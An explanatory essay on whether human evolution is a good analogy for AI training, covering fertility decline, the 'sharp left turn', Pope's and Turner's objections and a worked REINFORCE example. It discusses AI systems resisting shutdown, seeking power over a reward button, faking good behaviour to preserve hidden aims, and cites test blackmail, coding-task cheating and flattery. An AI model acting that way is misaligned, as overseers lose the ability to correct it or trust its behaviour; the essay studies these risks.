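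The Swedish parents may have been pursuing their children's success, their own comfort, or both. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes several theories of why fertility fell. One, called adaptive lag, is that people never evolved a psychology for choosing the best family size, because sex led to children anyway. Another is that parents tend to invest in their children's skills, and modern labour markets put almost no limit on how much they can usefully spend. On either theory, fertility falls below the level that would be best for fitness.

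### Success by the numbers

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argues that evolution succeeded in making people serve fitness, even though these data may seem to show an obvious failure. He says that success under natural selection is measured by how many copies of the genes exist, and that by this measure *Homo sapiens* is an enormous success. Humans far outnumber any other large wild animal. [Re]Group notes that there were fewer than 2.4 billion people in 1946 and that the eight-billionth was born in 2022.

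People achieved this growth mostly by pursuing proxies. They wanted food, so they learned to farm, and they wanted their children to live, so they developed vaccines and clean water. Their intelligence helped their genes because what they used it to get still tended to keep people alive. Anyone who thinks that capable minds inevitably destroy whatever their proxies once tracked has to explain this. People also weren't aiming for this growth, and another participant in the debate added that genes can be copied without the bodies they build having that goal.

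Cannell's measure is weak because it compares a species with its own past, while natural selection acts on differences between variants of a gene within a population. If a population doubles and every variant doubles with it, selection has favoured none of them. Growth in human numbers therefore shows that human behaviour has been good for human genes in general, but a gene that makes its carriers slightly less fertile than their neighbours still declines as a share of the population while the total rises. Similarly, a global fertility rate below 2.1 doesn't show that selection has failed, because the rate is an average and selection acts on the differences around it.

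Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI and psychology, draws a stronger conclusion from how selection works. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and is not a target that selection aims at. If a variant has a share p of the population and an average of w offspring, and the population as a whole has an average of w̄, its share in the next generation is

p′ = p × w / w̄

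Sotala gives the example of bacteria that can make a toxin and its antidote. Suppose they make up half of a colony and leave 1.2 offspring each because they poison their rivals, who leave 0.8. Their share rises from 50% to 60%. If the rivals all have the antidote, however, making the toxin only wastes energy. The toxin-makers might then leave 0.9 offspring each and their rivals 1.1, in which case their share would fall from 50% to 45%. The same formula applies in both cases, but selection favours making the toxin only in the first. Sotala argues that if only the formula stays constant, there was no single goal for humans to miss.

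He also points out that people today have much the same drives as their ancestors. Most still want children and plan to have them, and low birth rates are very recent. He accepts that old drives can lead to new behaviour in new conditions, and that it may differ from the old behaviour to an unknown degree. He objects to the stronger claim that the human record shows behaviour departing completely from what evolution had produced.

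Some people accept all of Sotala's biology but think the comparison still holds. One critic argued that drives differ in how closely they specify behaviour. The drive to breathe specifies nearly everything about breathing, whereas curiosity, altruism and the fear of death leave people to work out what to do. For most of history nobody could try to eradicate a disease. Once people learned how diseases spread, the same old motives led them to do something entirely new, and they eradicated smallpox in what was, by evolutionary standards, a very short time. On this view it doesn't matter whether selection ever had one fixed goal, because the argument requires only that drives produce very different actions when circumstances change. Sotala replied that people in the distant past would have recognised the motive for eradicating smallpox and probably cheered, so he did not see it as a great departure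 from human values.

Sotala seems right that "failure" is a misleading word for what selection did, since selection has no target. But the change can be described without one. A strong interest in sex and status used to go with having more children, and in many countries it no longer does. The meaning of Pérusse's findings therefore doesn't depend on whether fitness is called a goal.

### Offers a fitness-maximiser would accept

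People may not be trying to leave copies of their genes, however many they leave. Sperm donation is a good test because a child conceived from it carries half of the donor's genes, just like a child he raises, and someone else does the raising. A man who cared above all about copying his genes would pay a clinic to take his sperm, yet many clinics pay men to donate. A few men do behave rather like this. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a man who had fathered at least 550 children by donation to stop, and the case made the news because hardly anyone else does it. If every man tried, far too few women would want the sperm, so the example shows what one man passes up and not what men could gain together.

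Nate Soares, whose case for AI risk draws on this comparison, makes the same point with imaginary offers. Suppose a surgeon could replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a module that did everything useful the enjoyment did, such as leading you to safe places with plenty of food, but did it better. The surgeon would also make up for any loss of attractiveness to partners. Soares would refuse, and he expects most people would too.

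His more extreme offer is to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept at once. Soares would refuse, but he says he would gladly accept a similar exchange if the replacement pursued what he would value on full reflection. So he, at least, objects to the replacement's goal rather than to death itself. This is one person's report about an imagined case, but probably few people would want the gene-spreading version.

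Soares concedes that people care about children and that many care a great deal about having them, but he doubts that they care about the genes. He asks whether you would feel that nearly everything of value had been lost if your children could somehow move from biological bodies to silicon ones. Adoption supports his view, since parents love adopted children who share none of their genes. But many couples adopt only after trying to have a child of their own, so genetic relatedness seems to matter to them somewhat.

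None of this contradicts Cannell, because people can be very good for their genes without trying to be. But Cannell's population count doesn't answer Soares, who was describing what people want. The evidence that bears on Soares's claim is people's choices, including those of the Swedish families. Parents with money could have raised more children than they did, and they chose a path that led to richer descendants instead of more of them. That is hard to reconcile with an overriding aim of leaving descendants, though quite compatible with loving the ones they had.

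### Will it last?

Human population size reflects past growth and could mislead about the future. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before (1.5 / 2.1). Starting from nine billion, ten generations at that rate would leave about 310 million people. The decline would take nearly three centuries and still leave far more people than there are of any other ape, but it would undo most of the growth that Cannell cites.

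The forecasts disagree about when the world population will start to decline. The UN expects it to peak at 10.29 billion in 2084, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about nine billion in 2056, Qazinform reports. The two researchers studied 236 countries and territories and found a country-specific downward trend in 219, with none levelling off. They see nothing in an economy that would push fertility back to 2.1. UN DESA likewise considers a return to that level within thirty years very unlikely in countries where fertility is very low.

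Natural selection might raise fertility again. People who have many children in modern conditions contribute more to the next generation, and if their children tend to resemble them in this, average fertility should rise. Jason Collins and Lionel Page made this argument in 2019 and concluded that the UN's population forecasts were probably too low.

Suppose 90% of women have 1.2 children each, the other 10% have 3 each, and every daughter has as many children as her mother did.

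| Generation | Women, as % of the first generation | Share from the large-family group | Average children per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 1.38 |
| 2 | 66 | 22% | 1.59 |
| 3 | 50 | 41% | 1.94 |
| 4 | 46 | 63% | 2.34 |
| 5 | 51 | 81% | 2.66 |

The population falls by more than half and then starts to grow again. The result depends heavily on how many daughters have families the same size as their mothers did. If half the daughters of large families have small ones, and nobody switches the other way, average fertility settles at 1.5 and the population keeps shrinking. In this example, fertility returns to replacement only if at least 70% of the daughters of large families have large families themselves. Nobody knows the real figure, which depends on genes, upbringing, religion and how attractive the alternatives are by then.

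The lack of any upturn so far is weak evidence against such a recovery. The average mother is about 28 when she gives birth, so fewer than two generations have passed since 1978.

If selection does raise fertility, it may do so by changing which proxy people have. The sex drive may have caused what Ackley and Littman called shielding, in which useful behaviour protects a weak aim from selection. As long as sex reliably led to babies, people with little wish for children would have had them anyway, so selection would have done little to strengthen the wish. Now that contraception has removed this protection, people who want children for their own sake have more of them than people who only want sex. A direct desire for children could therefore spread, and it would be a much closer proxy for fitness than the sex drive.

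Selection takes many generations to adapt behaviour, but people's options can change within one. Cannell considered an extreme case in which a single medieval person gains magical power over the whole world and remakes it as he likes. Even Cannell, who thinks evolution succeeded, guessed only a 50% to 90% chance that the result would still score reasonably well on fitness. Greater power could also increase fitness. One reader of Soares pointed out that if people settled the galaxy they would spread their genes far more widely than any other animal could, though he doubted that they would.

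Soares's silicon children would be a much harder test of whether human behaviour serves fitness than contraception is. Contraception separates sex from offspring, but the love of children still roughly serves fitness. If parents could have children without genomes and loved them just as much, they might also satisfy their desire for children without passing on any genes. Selection would then favour people who declined to have such children, provided that enough people did.

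## The argument from evolution to trained systems

Soares and Yudkowsky use the human case to predict what AI developers will get from training. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), argues that a system's abilities will one day carry over to fields far from its training, and that its good behaviour will not carry over with them. He and Yudkowsky took up the theme again in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in a chapter whose title, according to the online *Resources for Chapter 4*, is "You Don't Get What You Train For". Put together, their argument goes roughly like this:

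1. Training strengthens whatever inner workings produce good behaviour. It does not install the goal that the developers have in mind.
2. Many different aims produce equally good behaviour in training, and a simple proxy is often easier to hit upon than the goal itself.
3. So training a system for a goal does not guarantee that the system will aim at that goal.
4. A system that becomes much more capable gains options it never had in training, and the options that best satisfy its proxies will no longer serve the goal.
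5. Developers cannot predict which proxies a system will have or what will satisfy them, and they will not find and correct every mismatch while they still can.
6. A system far more capable than people will get what it aims at, and very few aims, fully pursued, leave room for people.
7. So building such a system with anything like present methods will end in disaster.

Line 3 is a weak conclusion and line 7 is a very strong one, so someone can accept line 3 and reject line 7. Much of the dispute comes from people attacking one while their opponents defend the other.

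*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the chapter, illustrates the weak conclusion with squirrels. To store nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring, a squirrel would need to understand winter, eating and mating and how they connect. Its ancestors had to get through winters long before any of them could think that way, so selection favoured squirrels that simply wanted to hoard. The resulting drive is crude. In a handful of studies, squirrels left more than 70% of the nuts they hid unrecovered. Similarly, beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but they ignored visible leaks that researchers had silenced.

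### Ice cream and sucralose

In the book's best-known example, aliens study early humans and work out that people crave fat, sugar and salt. They could predict that people with better technology would enjoy something fatty, sweet and salty, but bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits that description at least as well as ice cream does. They would be even less likely to guess that people want the ice cream frozen and lose interest when it melts.

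Sucralose, an artificial sweetener, shows how new options can separate a proxy from what it once signalled. Sweetness used to signal calories, which ice cream still contains, but sucralose tastes sweet and provides no energy. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) applies this example to AI. Developers cannot directly give a system a desire to help people, so they train it on outward signs such as people's approval. With more power, the system might find that drugging people gets the most approval. Or training might leave it with an odd internal preference, which it could best satisfy with something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

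The ice cream example supports less than it seems to. The aliens predicted the ingredients correctly and were wrong only about the recipe. If they had also known how the sweet receptor worked, they could have predicted sucralose in outline, because people would probably like whatever triggered the receptor. An outline is enough for many purposes. A developer who knew that a system wanted approval could see that giving it power over people was a bad idea without foreseeing the drugs. The example is more worrying if developers don't even know the ingredients, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is usually the case with a trained network.

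### Why abilities might outrun aims

Soares also expects trouble for a reason that doesn't depend on biology. He argues that training on many different tasks teaches a system the same skills of forming accurate beliefs and making plans that work, much as counting apples and counting sheep teach the same arithmetic. He compares these skills to a well that systems slide into once they get close enough. The well doesn't determine which goals a system uses those skills to pursue, and Soares sees no similarly strong pull towards the goals its developers intended.

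In Soares's illustration, a fictional company called OpenMind trains a system in many games and simulations. The system follows goals described in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions as well as it answers any others. The staff decide that alignment was easy. Then the system's abilities jump, an event Soares calls the "sharp left turn". What it learned about avoiding wishful thinking still works, but its willingness to be switched off does not last, because a good planner can work out that being off would make it achieve less of almost any goal.

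In the human parallel, apes ate and had sex without reasoning about fitness because they couldn't. People did not switch to such reasoning once they could, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. Soares notes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their enjoyment of a good meal with calculations about reproduction.

This is hard to fault as support for the weak conclusion. One contributor to *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, an online discussion from 2023, calls evolution a perfectly fine example of the point that a model trained on a reward need not aim at that reward, or even know what it is. Other examples would work equally well, such as Hubinger and colleagues' system that might head for red things instead of doors. The strong conclusion needs much more support, and Soares grants that developers have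 a better chance than natural selection did because they can foresee these difficulties and adjust their training.

### What natural selection could not supervise

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks evolution differs so much from AI training that it should hardly affect forecasts about AI. His main reason is that natural selection does not correct a brain as it learns over a lifetime, whereas developers directly update the network that acts.

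Pope uses this difference to explain the human leap in ability. By his rough estimate, a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while the genome gets one. If people pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. On this account, humans pulled ahead because culture preserved learning that had previously been lost when people died. AI developers have no comparable source of unused learning, because they already use most of their computing power to train the network itself. Pope says that to recreate the human leap, they would have to build an inner learner whose objective does not account for human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process gets, and leave it unsupervised.

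Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, doubts this account of history. Animals already pass on information without genes, through teaching, imitation and structures such as beaver dams, and about a tenth of the neurons in some areas of a monkey's brain respond to actions it sees others perform. If information could already be passed on in these ways, it is odd that so much of the benefit remained unused. Kulveit imagines an alternative in which an ancestor who repeats exactly the right 128 bits of culture can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50%. In that case, ancestors could already transmit enough information and lacked only that particular message. He doesn't claim that this happened, only that nobody understands the origin of culture well enough to rule out sudden jumps of that kind. He also thinks that AI training leaves plenty of room for improvement, since GPT-4 didn't retain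 what a person had explained to it when they started a new conversation.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that AI systems that do AI research or seek out their own training data would closely resemble people working out how to teach the next generation. Pope thinks the resemblance is moderate for data gathering and low for research. He also lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects none of the advances to seriously disrupt any of the techniques. His list dates from 2023, so it is evidence about methods people had already tried together, on systems much weaker than today's.

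The argument doesn't require a sudden leap in capability. A system that improved gradually could still reach options that its training never covered, though its developers would have more time to notice.

Pope also rejects the usual view that the human taste for ice cream is a case of bad generalisation. When a person eats ice cream, the innate reward signal fires and makes the person more likely to eat it again, so the learner comes to pursue exactly what it was rewarded for. On this account, ancestral and modern people are separate training runs on different data, rather than one learner that trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one. Pope advises developers not to reward a system for the equivalent of eating ice cream if they don't want it to acquire the taste.

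One reader asked whether this amounted to "use the true reward function". Another objected that developers choose a reward mechanism rather than each reward, so they are in the same position as evolution once a system keeps learning outside its curated data. Mowshowitz was not reassured by the idea of separate training runs, since it means that a system's aims depend heavily on the details of its data. This baffled Pope, because developers control the data and the training conditions.

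Pope seems right that the ice cream failure is a gap between fitness and the reward. It is little evidence about whether a learner adopts aims other than the ones its reward supports. But that doesn't make the failure easy to avoid. According to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, developers often reinforced language models for flattering users, and some models then flattered people even when doing so fed a psychosis. On Pope's own reading, this is the same failure, because the developers rewarded the wrong thing. They did so despite having every power that he says evolution lacked. They could also see the result and retrain.

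### Does finer control help?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the blog of their AI company, Mechanize. They argue that selecting genomes is like training a program that trains a network, so it is unsurprising that the network picks up quirks nobody could predict from the outer objective. Training the network directly should tie its behaviour much more closely to its training data. They compare this to upbringing, where a child raised among people who all consider lending at interest immoral will very probably agree.

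In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept this difference but draw the opposite lesson. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, or 750 megabytes, and had to encode a whole brain. That left no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe. Genes that made people care about their friends were a simpler way to make them seem like good friends. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts each of a network's numbers to improve its score, can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so the shortcut is less necessary. A system could learn to behave like a friend in every situation it meets in training without caring about anyone.

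This is an interesting hypothesis, but it changes what evolution contributes to the argument. The squirrel example relies on the claim that evolution and gradient descent both tend to produce whatever solution is easiest, while the reply about friendship relies on gradient descent doing this less than evolution does. Both could be true to some degree. Still, finding out how strongly gradient descent favours simple solutions, and whether caring is one of them, would require studying networks. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise using biological comparisons with care.

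The difference Pope relies on could also shrink. Charlie Steiner, replying in the 2023 discussion, suggested that future systems may do much of their learning after training, in which case evolution could be a better comparison than human learning. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later and mostly pessimistic review, sets out the case that alignment generalises further than capabilities, as well as Soares's case for the reverse. It traces part of the disagreement to how much autonomy or supervision each side imagines. A system that learns by itself for months, pursuing goals nobody checks, is rather like a person whose genome cannot correct what they learn during their lifetime, but the comparison does not fit a system that developers test and retrain every few weeks.

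### Breeding and the size of the problem

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training language models on human feedback, argued in 2022 that animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because developers shape training on purpose. He thought that people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite plausibly have both traits across the present range of human behaviour, and that careful breeding by friendly people might keep working far beyond that range. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* also replaces natural selection with breeding, in response to the book's fourth chapter. Kaj Sotala, whose view of fitness as a measure rather than a target supports the same conclusion, adds that developers can hold their criterion constant, while natural selection favours different traits as conditions change.

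One participant in the debate thinks the comparison with dog breeding fails because a breeder can reject a dog that bites, but sees only how dogs behave in kennels and houses. A helpful assistant that became able to take over the world would have far more options than before, and nobody can test in advance how it would use them. Giving a general one battalion at a time doesn't test what he would do with the whole army, and telling someone that he is now emperor of the galaxy doesn't work because he won't believe it. The comparison with evolution is closer on this point, because natural selection never tested people with modern technology before they had it.

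The philosopher William MacAskill thinks evolution is a fine analogy for giving lay readers the gist of training, but a bad one for conveying how hard alignment is. Evolution had no goal of producing creatures that would maximise fitness in unfamiliar conditions, whereas developers do try to make systems behave well in such conditions. Developers can observe a system in a wide range of environments, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour. They can also shape each system in detail throughout training, examine its internal workings to some extent, and train against a desire for power, which evolution often rewarded.

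Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had left out most of the book's argument. Gillen reads the book as using evolution only to support the claim that the relationship between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. The book adds that these complications are hard to spot and fix, and that some will appear only after a system has reflected on its aims, corrected itself or built other systems. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would warn only against fools building such a system if every complication appeared early and were easy to fix. Others told Gillen that few readers would divide the argument as he had, and that the book never clearly separates one training run from the whole process of testing and revision.

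MacAskill and Gillen disagree about the book, but both think that we can't judge the difficulty of alignment from evolution alone. Their main disagreement is about detecting and repairing unintended behaviour. MacAskill lists tools for doing this, and Gillen answers that the current tools aren't working well, because language models keep behaving in ways their developers did not intend. This would be strong evidence if the behaviour resisted repair, but Barnett and colleagues think it mostly does not. They say that language models became dramatically more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw problems and patched them.

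Yudkowsky and Soares reply that patching works only until a system can resist correction, and that after that every remedy must work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and that AI systems will presumably spend time in the same middle range. That is plausible, but a middle period helps only if the faults that matter appear during it. If a system would misuse complete control but behaves well with anything less, its developers will find nothing to patch during that period.

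### Changed descendants

The economist Robin Hanson objects in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) that the book's argument proves too much. The argument assumes that we can predict very little about what a mind will want later from how it was trained or selected, and that most possible wants are worthless to us. But our descendants will also change through selection and learning. If they grow much more powerful than any people who remain as we are now, the same reasoning implies that they will kill those people and live joyless lives. Hardly anyone believes this, so Hanson concludes that something in the argument must be wrong.

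Hanson rejects two answers he expects. He doesn't see why it should matter if AI changes faster than people do in clock time, and human culture also changes quickly. He thinks culture makes people's desires pliable enough, even if they are less pliable than a network's. He also doubts that joy is rare among possible minds, that past training predicts nothing, and that all influence over later minds must happen at the start.

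A different answer, from a comment beneath the essay, is that good things survive into the future because people who love them deliberately make others who love them too. Most ways of putting iron together don't produce an engine, and random changes to a car's blueprint would ruin it, but competent engineers can change the design without ruining it because they choose the changes.

The answer saves the argument, but it implies that we should also fear undirected change in our descendants, and much cultural change is undirected. Parents have never had a detailed plan for their children's values, yet those values have usually been recognisable to the grandparents. A better explanation may be that each generation starts with nearly the same genes, so the same kinds of innate reward signal shape every child whatever the culture. AI systems don't share that starting point, and descendants with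 heavily edited genomes might not either. If this is right, Hanson's objection has less force against fears about AI, but it still counts against the claim that we can infer almost nothing from training and selection about what the resulting minds will want.

### Does it help to know the goal?

Early humans knew nothing of genes, but an AI system trained on human writing has a fair idea of what kindness is before its developers start rewarding it for being kind. Some alignment researchers think AI training therefore avoids the main cause of the mismatch between human goals and genetic fitness. They argue that evolution could not strengthen a concept of genetic fitness that humans lacked, whereas developers can find and strengthen a concept that is already in the network.

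One critic tested this against a goal early humans could easily represent, which was having many surviving grandchildren. That goal would have been a far better proxy for fitness than the mixture people ended up with, but introspection suggests that selection never made the desire for it very strong. The critic felt better picturing two grandchildren than none, but worse picturing a hundred, and found that a wish to read books influenced an ordinary day far more than any thought of descendants. So a mind can have the concept of a good proxy, and selection can favour achieving it, without it becoming the mind's chief aim.

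A defender of the original idea answered that having the concept is only one requirement. People must also sometimes use it to make plans and carry them out, those plans must succeed more often than following simpler urges would, and genes must be able to strengthen the tendency. The concept of grandchildren may not have met these further requirements, since it is hard to trace how a friendship or a stubbed toe affects the number of grandchildren a person has. In a simulation by Sorg and colleagues, a bird stopped needing its novelty reward once it could plan eight steps ahead, which suggests that a better planner would have less use for such proxies.

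Some of these obstacles are weaker in AI. A network's weights shape its concepts much more directly than genes shape thoughts, and developers can reward a plan on the day the system makes it instead of waiting generations for the result. Other obstacles remain. Training, like evolution, works by modifying existing mechanisms, and a quick rule of thumb often scores as well as careful reasoning about what people want. The grandchildren example therefore shows that representing a goal is not enough to make a mind pursue it, but not how much representation helps when the goal is also easy to act on and quick to reward.

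### Learning from human text

Language models come to represent human goals through pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of mostly human text before it receives any rewards. Evolution has no equivalent stage, since no creature spent its early life absorbing a detailed account of what natural selection favours. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that modern systems are exposed to human values directly in training, and that developers can penalise behaviour that conflicts with those values. On this view, a modest amount of later reward tends to strengthen something the network has already learned from people, and does not need to build a new aim from nothing.

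Yudkowsky and Soares answer the title question of *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* with the example of an actress who learns to predict each drunk in a particular bar. This doesn't make her drunk, and getting drunk would make her predictions worse because she would start confusing one drunk with another. People often predict anger by feeling a little of it themselves, but that works because they share a brain design with the angry person. A network starts with nothing in common with the people it predicts, so it has no reason to use the same method. They say that if a model were trained only on kind things people have written, its writing might move readers to tears but would still be a performance.

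The actress shows that predicting a trait does not require having it, but the analogy may mislead about whether a network has aims of its own. She had a life and desires before she walked into the bar, and she still has them when she leaves. A network starts pretraining with random weights and no desires. Later training selects some of the characters it can portray and makes it act as them all the time, including when it uses tools and works on long tasks. The analogy assumes that something with different aims, which deserves to be called the actress, remains after this training, but that is the question at issue.

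Barnett and colleagues think the evidence favours human-like drives in AI models. Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of alien drives in cases such as blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that people blackmail and cheat, and that Hitler was a person. But a model that has learned to predict people would probably misbehave in human-like ways whatever its drives, so the resemblance is weak evidence for either side. Even human-like drives would not be very reassuring, because some people have used great power to do great harm.

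### If selection went on

Humans understood inclusive fitness only in the twentieth century, and selection has had no time to act on that understanding. AI training, by contrast, can continue long after a system understands what its grader rewards. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has proposed a thought experiment that fits AI training better, in which selection keeps acting for many generations on people who know exactly what it favours.

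At least three outcomes seem possible. People might come to value the spread of their genes for its own sake. They might keep roughly the drives they have, adjusted to serve fitness more closely, such as by a stronger wish for babies and a distaste for contraception. Or they might want something quite different, such as to survive and take power, and have many children only because they know selection will otherwise remove their line.

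If people of every kind have four children each, selection does not favor one kind over another, because it acts only through the number of descendants. The kinds would still behave very differently if conditions changed, for example if they were offered a treatment that replaces a child's DNA with machinery that prevents all disease. Yudkowsky and Soares, who describe this hypothetical treatment in *A lot of people want kids*, expect that most present-day parents would eventually accept it. People with improved drives might accept it too, because their children would still be children. People who valued their genes would refuse. The strategists would do whatever selection required, and if selection ended, they would stop having children they did not want.

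It isn't obvious which kind would become most common. Selection usually modifies what exists, which favors improved drives because they require the smallest change from present human nature. Strategists have to work out repeatedly why another child serves their real aim, which takes thought and invites mistakes. But almost any long-term aim could produce a strategist, while only one aim produces a person who values gene copies. The same uncertainty applies to an AI system that understands its training. It might adopt the developers' intent, have well-adjusted proxies that fail under new conditions, or behave well to get through training with some other aim intact. The developers could not tell which of these they had from good scores alone.

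### How much one case can support

In the fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, a pessimist called Doomimir promises empirical evidence and then brings up human evolution. His sceptical opponent, Simplicia, had hoped for research on how neural networks learn, and complains of hearing "the same analogy to an unrelated field" for fifteen years.

How far a case from another field should move someone depends on how likely it was under each explanation. Let G be the hypothesis that optimisation in general tends to produce minds whose abilities outrun their intended aims, and let H be what happened with humans. Then

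odds of G after H = odds of G before H × P(H | G) / P(H | not G)

Suppose someone initially gives G a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If H is ten times more likely when G is true than when it is false, observing H raises the odds to 2.5 to 1, or about 71%. Pope thinks the peculiar features of natural selection would have produced H whether or not G is true. If so, the likelihood ratio is about 1, and the probability stays at 20%.

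Mowshowitz argues that the ratio can't be exactly 1. If people had turned out to plan consciously for genetic fitness, and civilisation had developed slowly over millions of years, everyone would have found that reassuring about AI, so what actually happened must be at least somewhat worrying. Pope replies that such a world would contradict nearly everything he believes about how optimisation works, so he can't say what he would conclude in it. Mowshowitz's logic is sound for anyone who would have felt reassured, but it establishes only the direction of the evidence, not its strength.

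One case can't support near certainty, even for someone who rejects all of Pope's objections. If humans are a random draw from all the minds that such processes produce, and every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, then one failure raises the expected rate from a half to two-thirds and leaves a one-in-four chance that the true rate is below a half. The weak conclusion has much more evidence, since beavers and squirrels also pursue proxies. The strong argument needs a mind whose abilities suddenly go far beyond its training and that stops pursuing the training goal. This has happened at most once, and even that case is disputed because the human population has grown so much.

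Confidence in the strong conclusion must therefore come from the claims about detection, repair and power. Barnett and colleagues object that these claims can't be tested because they predict catastrophe in future systems but nothing definite about present ones. Soares anticipated this objection in 2022. He said that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, since a chimpanzee follows human cues better than a squirrel does but is no more likely to give up its hunger for the sake of fitness. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that seeing systems pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp turn might too, though he couldn't say which thresholds. He also admitted that most of the advance warning he expected had already arrived, so remaining sceptics would probably stay unconvinced until it was too late, which he called an inconvenient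 property of his view.

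## The argument from learning within a lifetime

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner prefer to compare AI training with learning within a single human lifetime, in which an innate reward signal trains the brain. Adults usually end up caring about friends, projects and principles, and think little about the signal itself. A man whose closest friend is ill wants the friend to recover. He would not consider it equally good to receive an injection that made his reward circuits respond as if the friend had recovered.

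If trained AI systems turn out the same way, many researchers were wrong to expect that a system trained by reinforcement learning would want reward above all else. They worried that such a system would end up wireheading, which means triggering the reward signal directly, without the events it was meant to track. Turner thinks reinforcement learning does not normally produce such a system, and that people are a good example of what it does produce. The comparison is less comforting about whether a system will care about the right things, since people with much the same reward circuits have devoted their lives to things as different as cathedrals, football clubs and racial purity.

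### Turner's argument

Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, begins his case in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) with someone who goes out for pizza after work. The taste triggers her innate reward signal, and her brain then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, a process called credit assignment. She had been thinking that it would be fun to see her friends, that the pizza shop was nearby and that she should get out her wallet. None of these thoughts was about the reward signal, so the signal makes her more inclined to think about friends and pizza, but not about reward.

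She could have been thinking, "Eating this will activate my reward circuitry." Turner accepts that the signal would then strengthen that thought, and that enough repetition could lead her to pursue the signal for its own sake. But she would have to be thinking that way already. Even then, she would also be thinking about the street and the shop, and some of the reinforcement would go to those thoughts.

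Turner applies the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computation led the robot to the trash. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does and considers pressing it. It has to judge this plan by its current aims, which concern trash. Pressing the button would train it to press the button again, and less trash would reach the can, so it leaves the button alone. Pope adds that the robot might still seek power over the button, without any interest in reward, to stop anyone from changing its aims.

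Training keeps whatever scores well, but Turner argues that this doesn't mean it must favour systems that care about the score, since the same logic would make humans fitness-maximisers. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training, such as reaching red things in Hubinger and colleagues' maze.

His conclusion is about what he calls a reward optimiser, a system that reliably chooses reward when it must choose between getting reward and completing the task. This definition is demanding enough that a system might think about its grader constantly, and use what it knows to get through training for some further purpose, without meeting it.

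### What the update does to a network

The argument depends on what reward does inside a learning algorithm. According to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the algorithms that popularised training language models on human feedback were policy-gradient methods. In the simplest of these, REINFORCE, each action is followed by the update

θ ← θ + α R ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

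Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability that a network with adjustable numbers θ chooses action a in situation s. The term beginning with ∇ is the direction to change θ to make that action more likely. The learning rate α and the reward R only determine how far θ moves along that direction and, if R is negative, reverse it.

Suppose a robot has one adjustable number, θ, and two possible actions, putting trash in the can or leaving it. It puts the trash in the can with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and α is 1. The direction term is then 1 − p after the robot uses the can and −p after it leaves the trash. The robot gets a reward of 2 for using the can and 0 for leaving the trash.

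| Attempt | Probability of using the can | What the robot does | Reward | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Uses the can | 2 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 0.73 | Leaves the trash | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.73 | Uses the can | 2 | +0.54 |
| 4 | 0.82 | Uses the can | 2 | +0.35 |
| 5 | 0.87 | | | |

The reward multiplies the size of the change, so if the trainer had halved the reward to 1 and doubled the learning rate to 2, every other number in the table would be the same. The robot receives the state of the room as its input, and the reward of 2 never enters the network. If the trainer now stopped the updates and rewarded leaving trash on the floor, the robot would still use the can 87% of the time.

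The algorithm as a whole does pursue reward in a sense, because the average update raises the expected reward. In the example, the average change in θ is

α p(1 − p)(R_can − R_leave)

which is positive whenever using the can pays more. A process can thus push a network towards higher reward although the network has no representation of reward. The formula also shows that training does little to strengthen an action the network hardly ever takes, since the average change shrinks towards zero with p.

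### Why people leave intense rewards alone

Some textbook theorems guarantee that a learner will eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that if these theorems applied to people, everyone would become a drug addict. One algorithm they cover, value iteration, repeatedly updates the value of each state using the values of the states it can lead to. Suppose a drug worth 1,000 units of reward is thirty steps away, each step's delay cuts value by 1%, and staying at home earns one unit per step forever. The drug is worth 1,000 × 0.99^30 ≈ 740 now and staying at home is worth 100, so the policy the algorithm computes is to leave home and get the drug.

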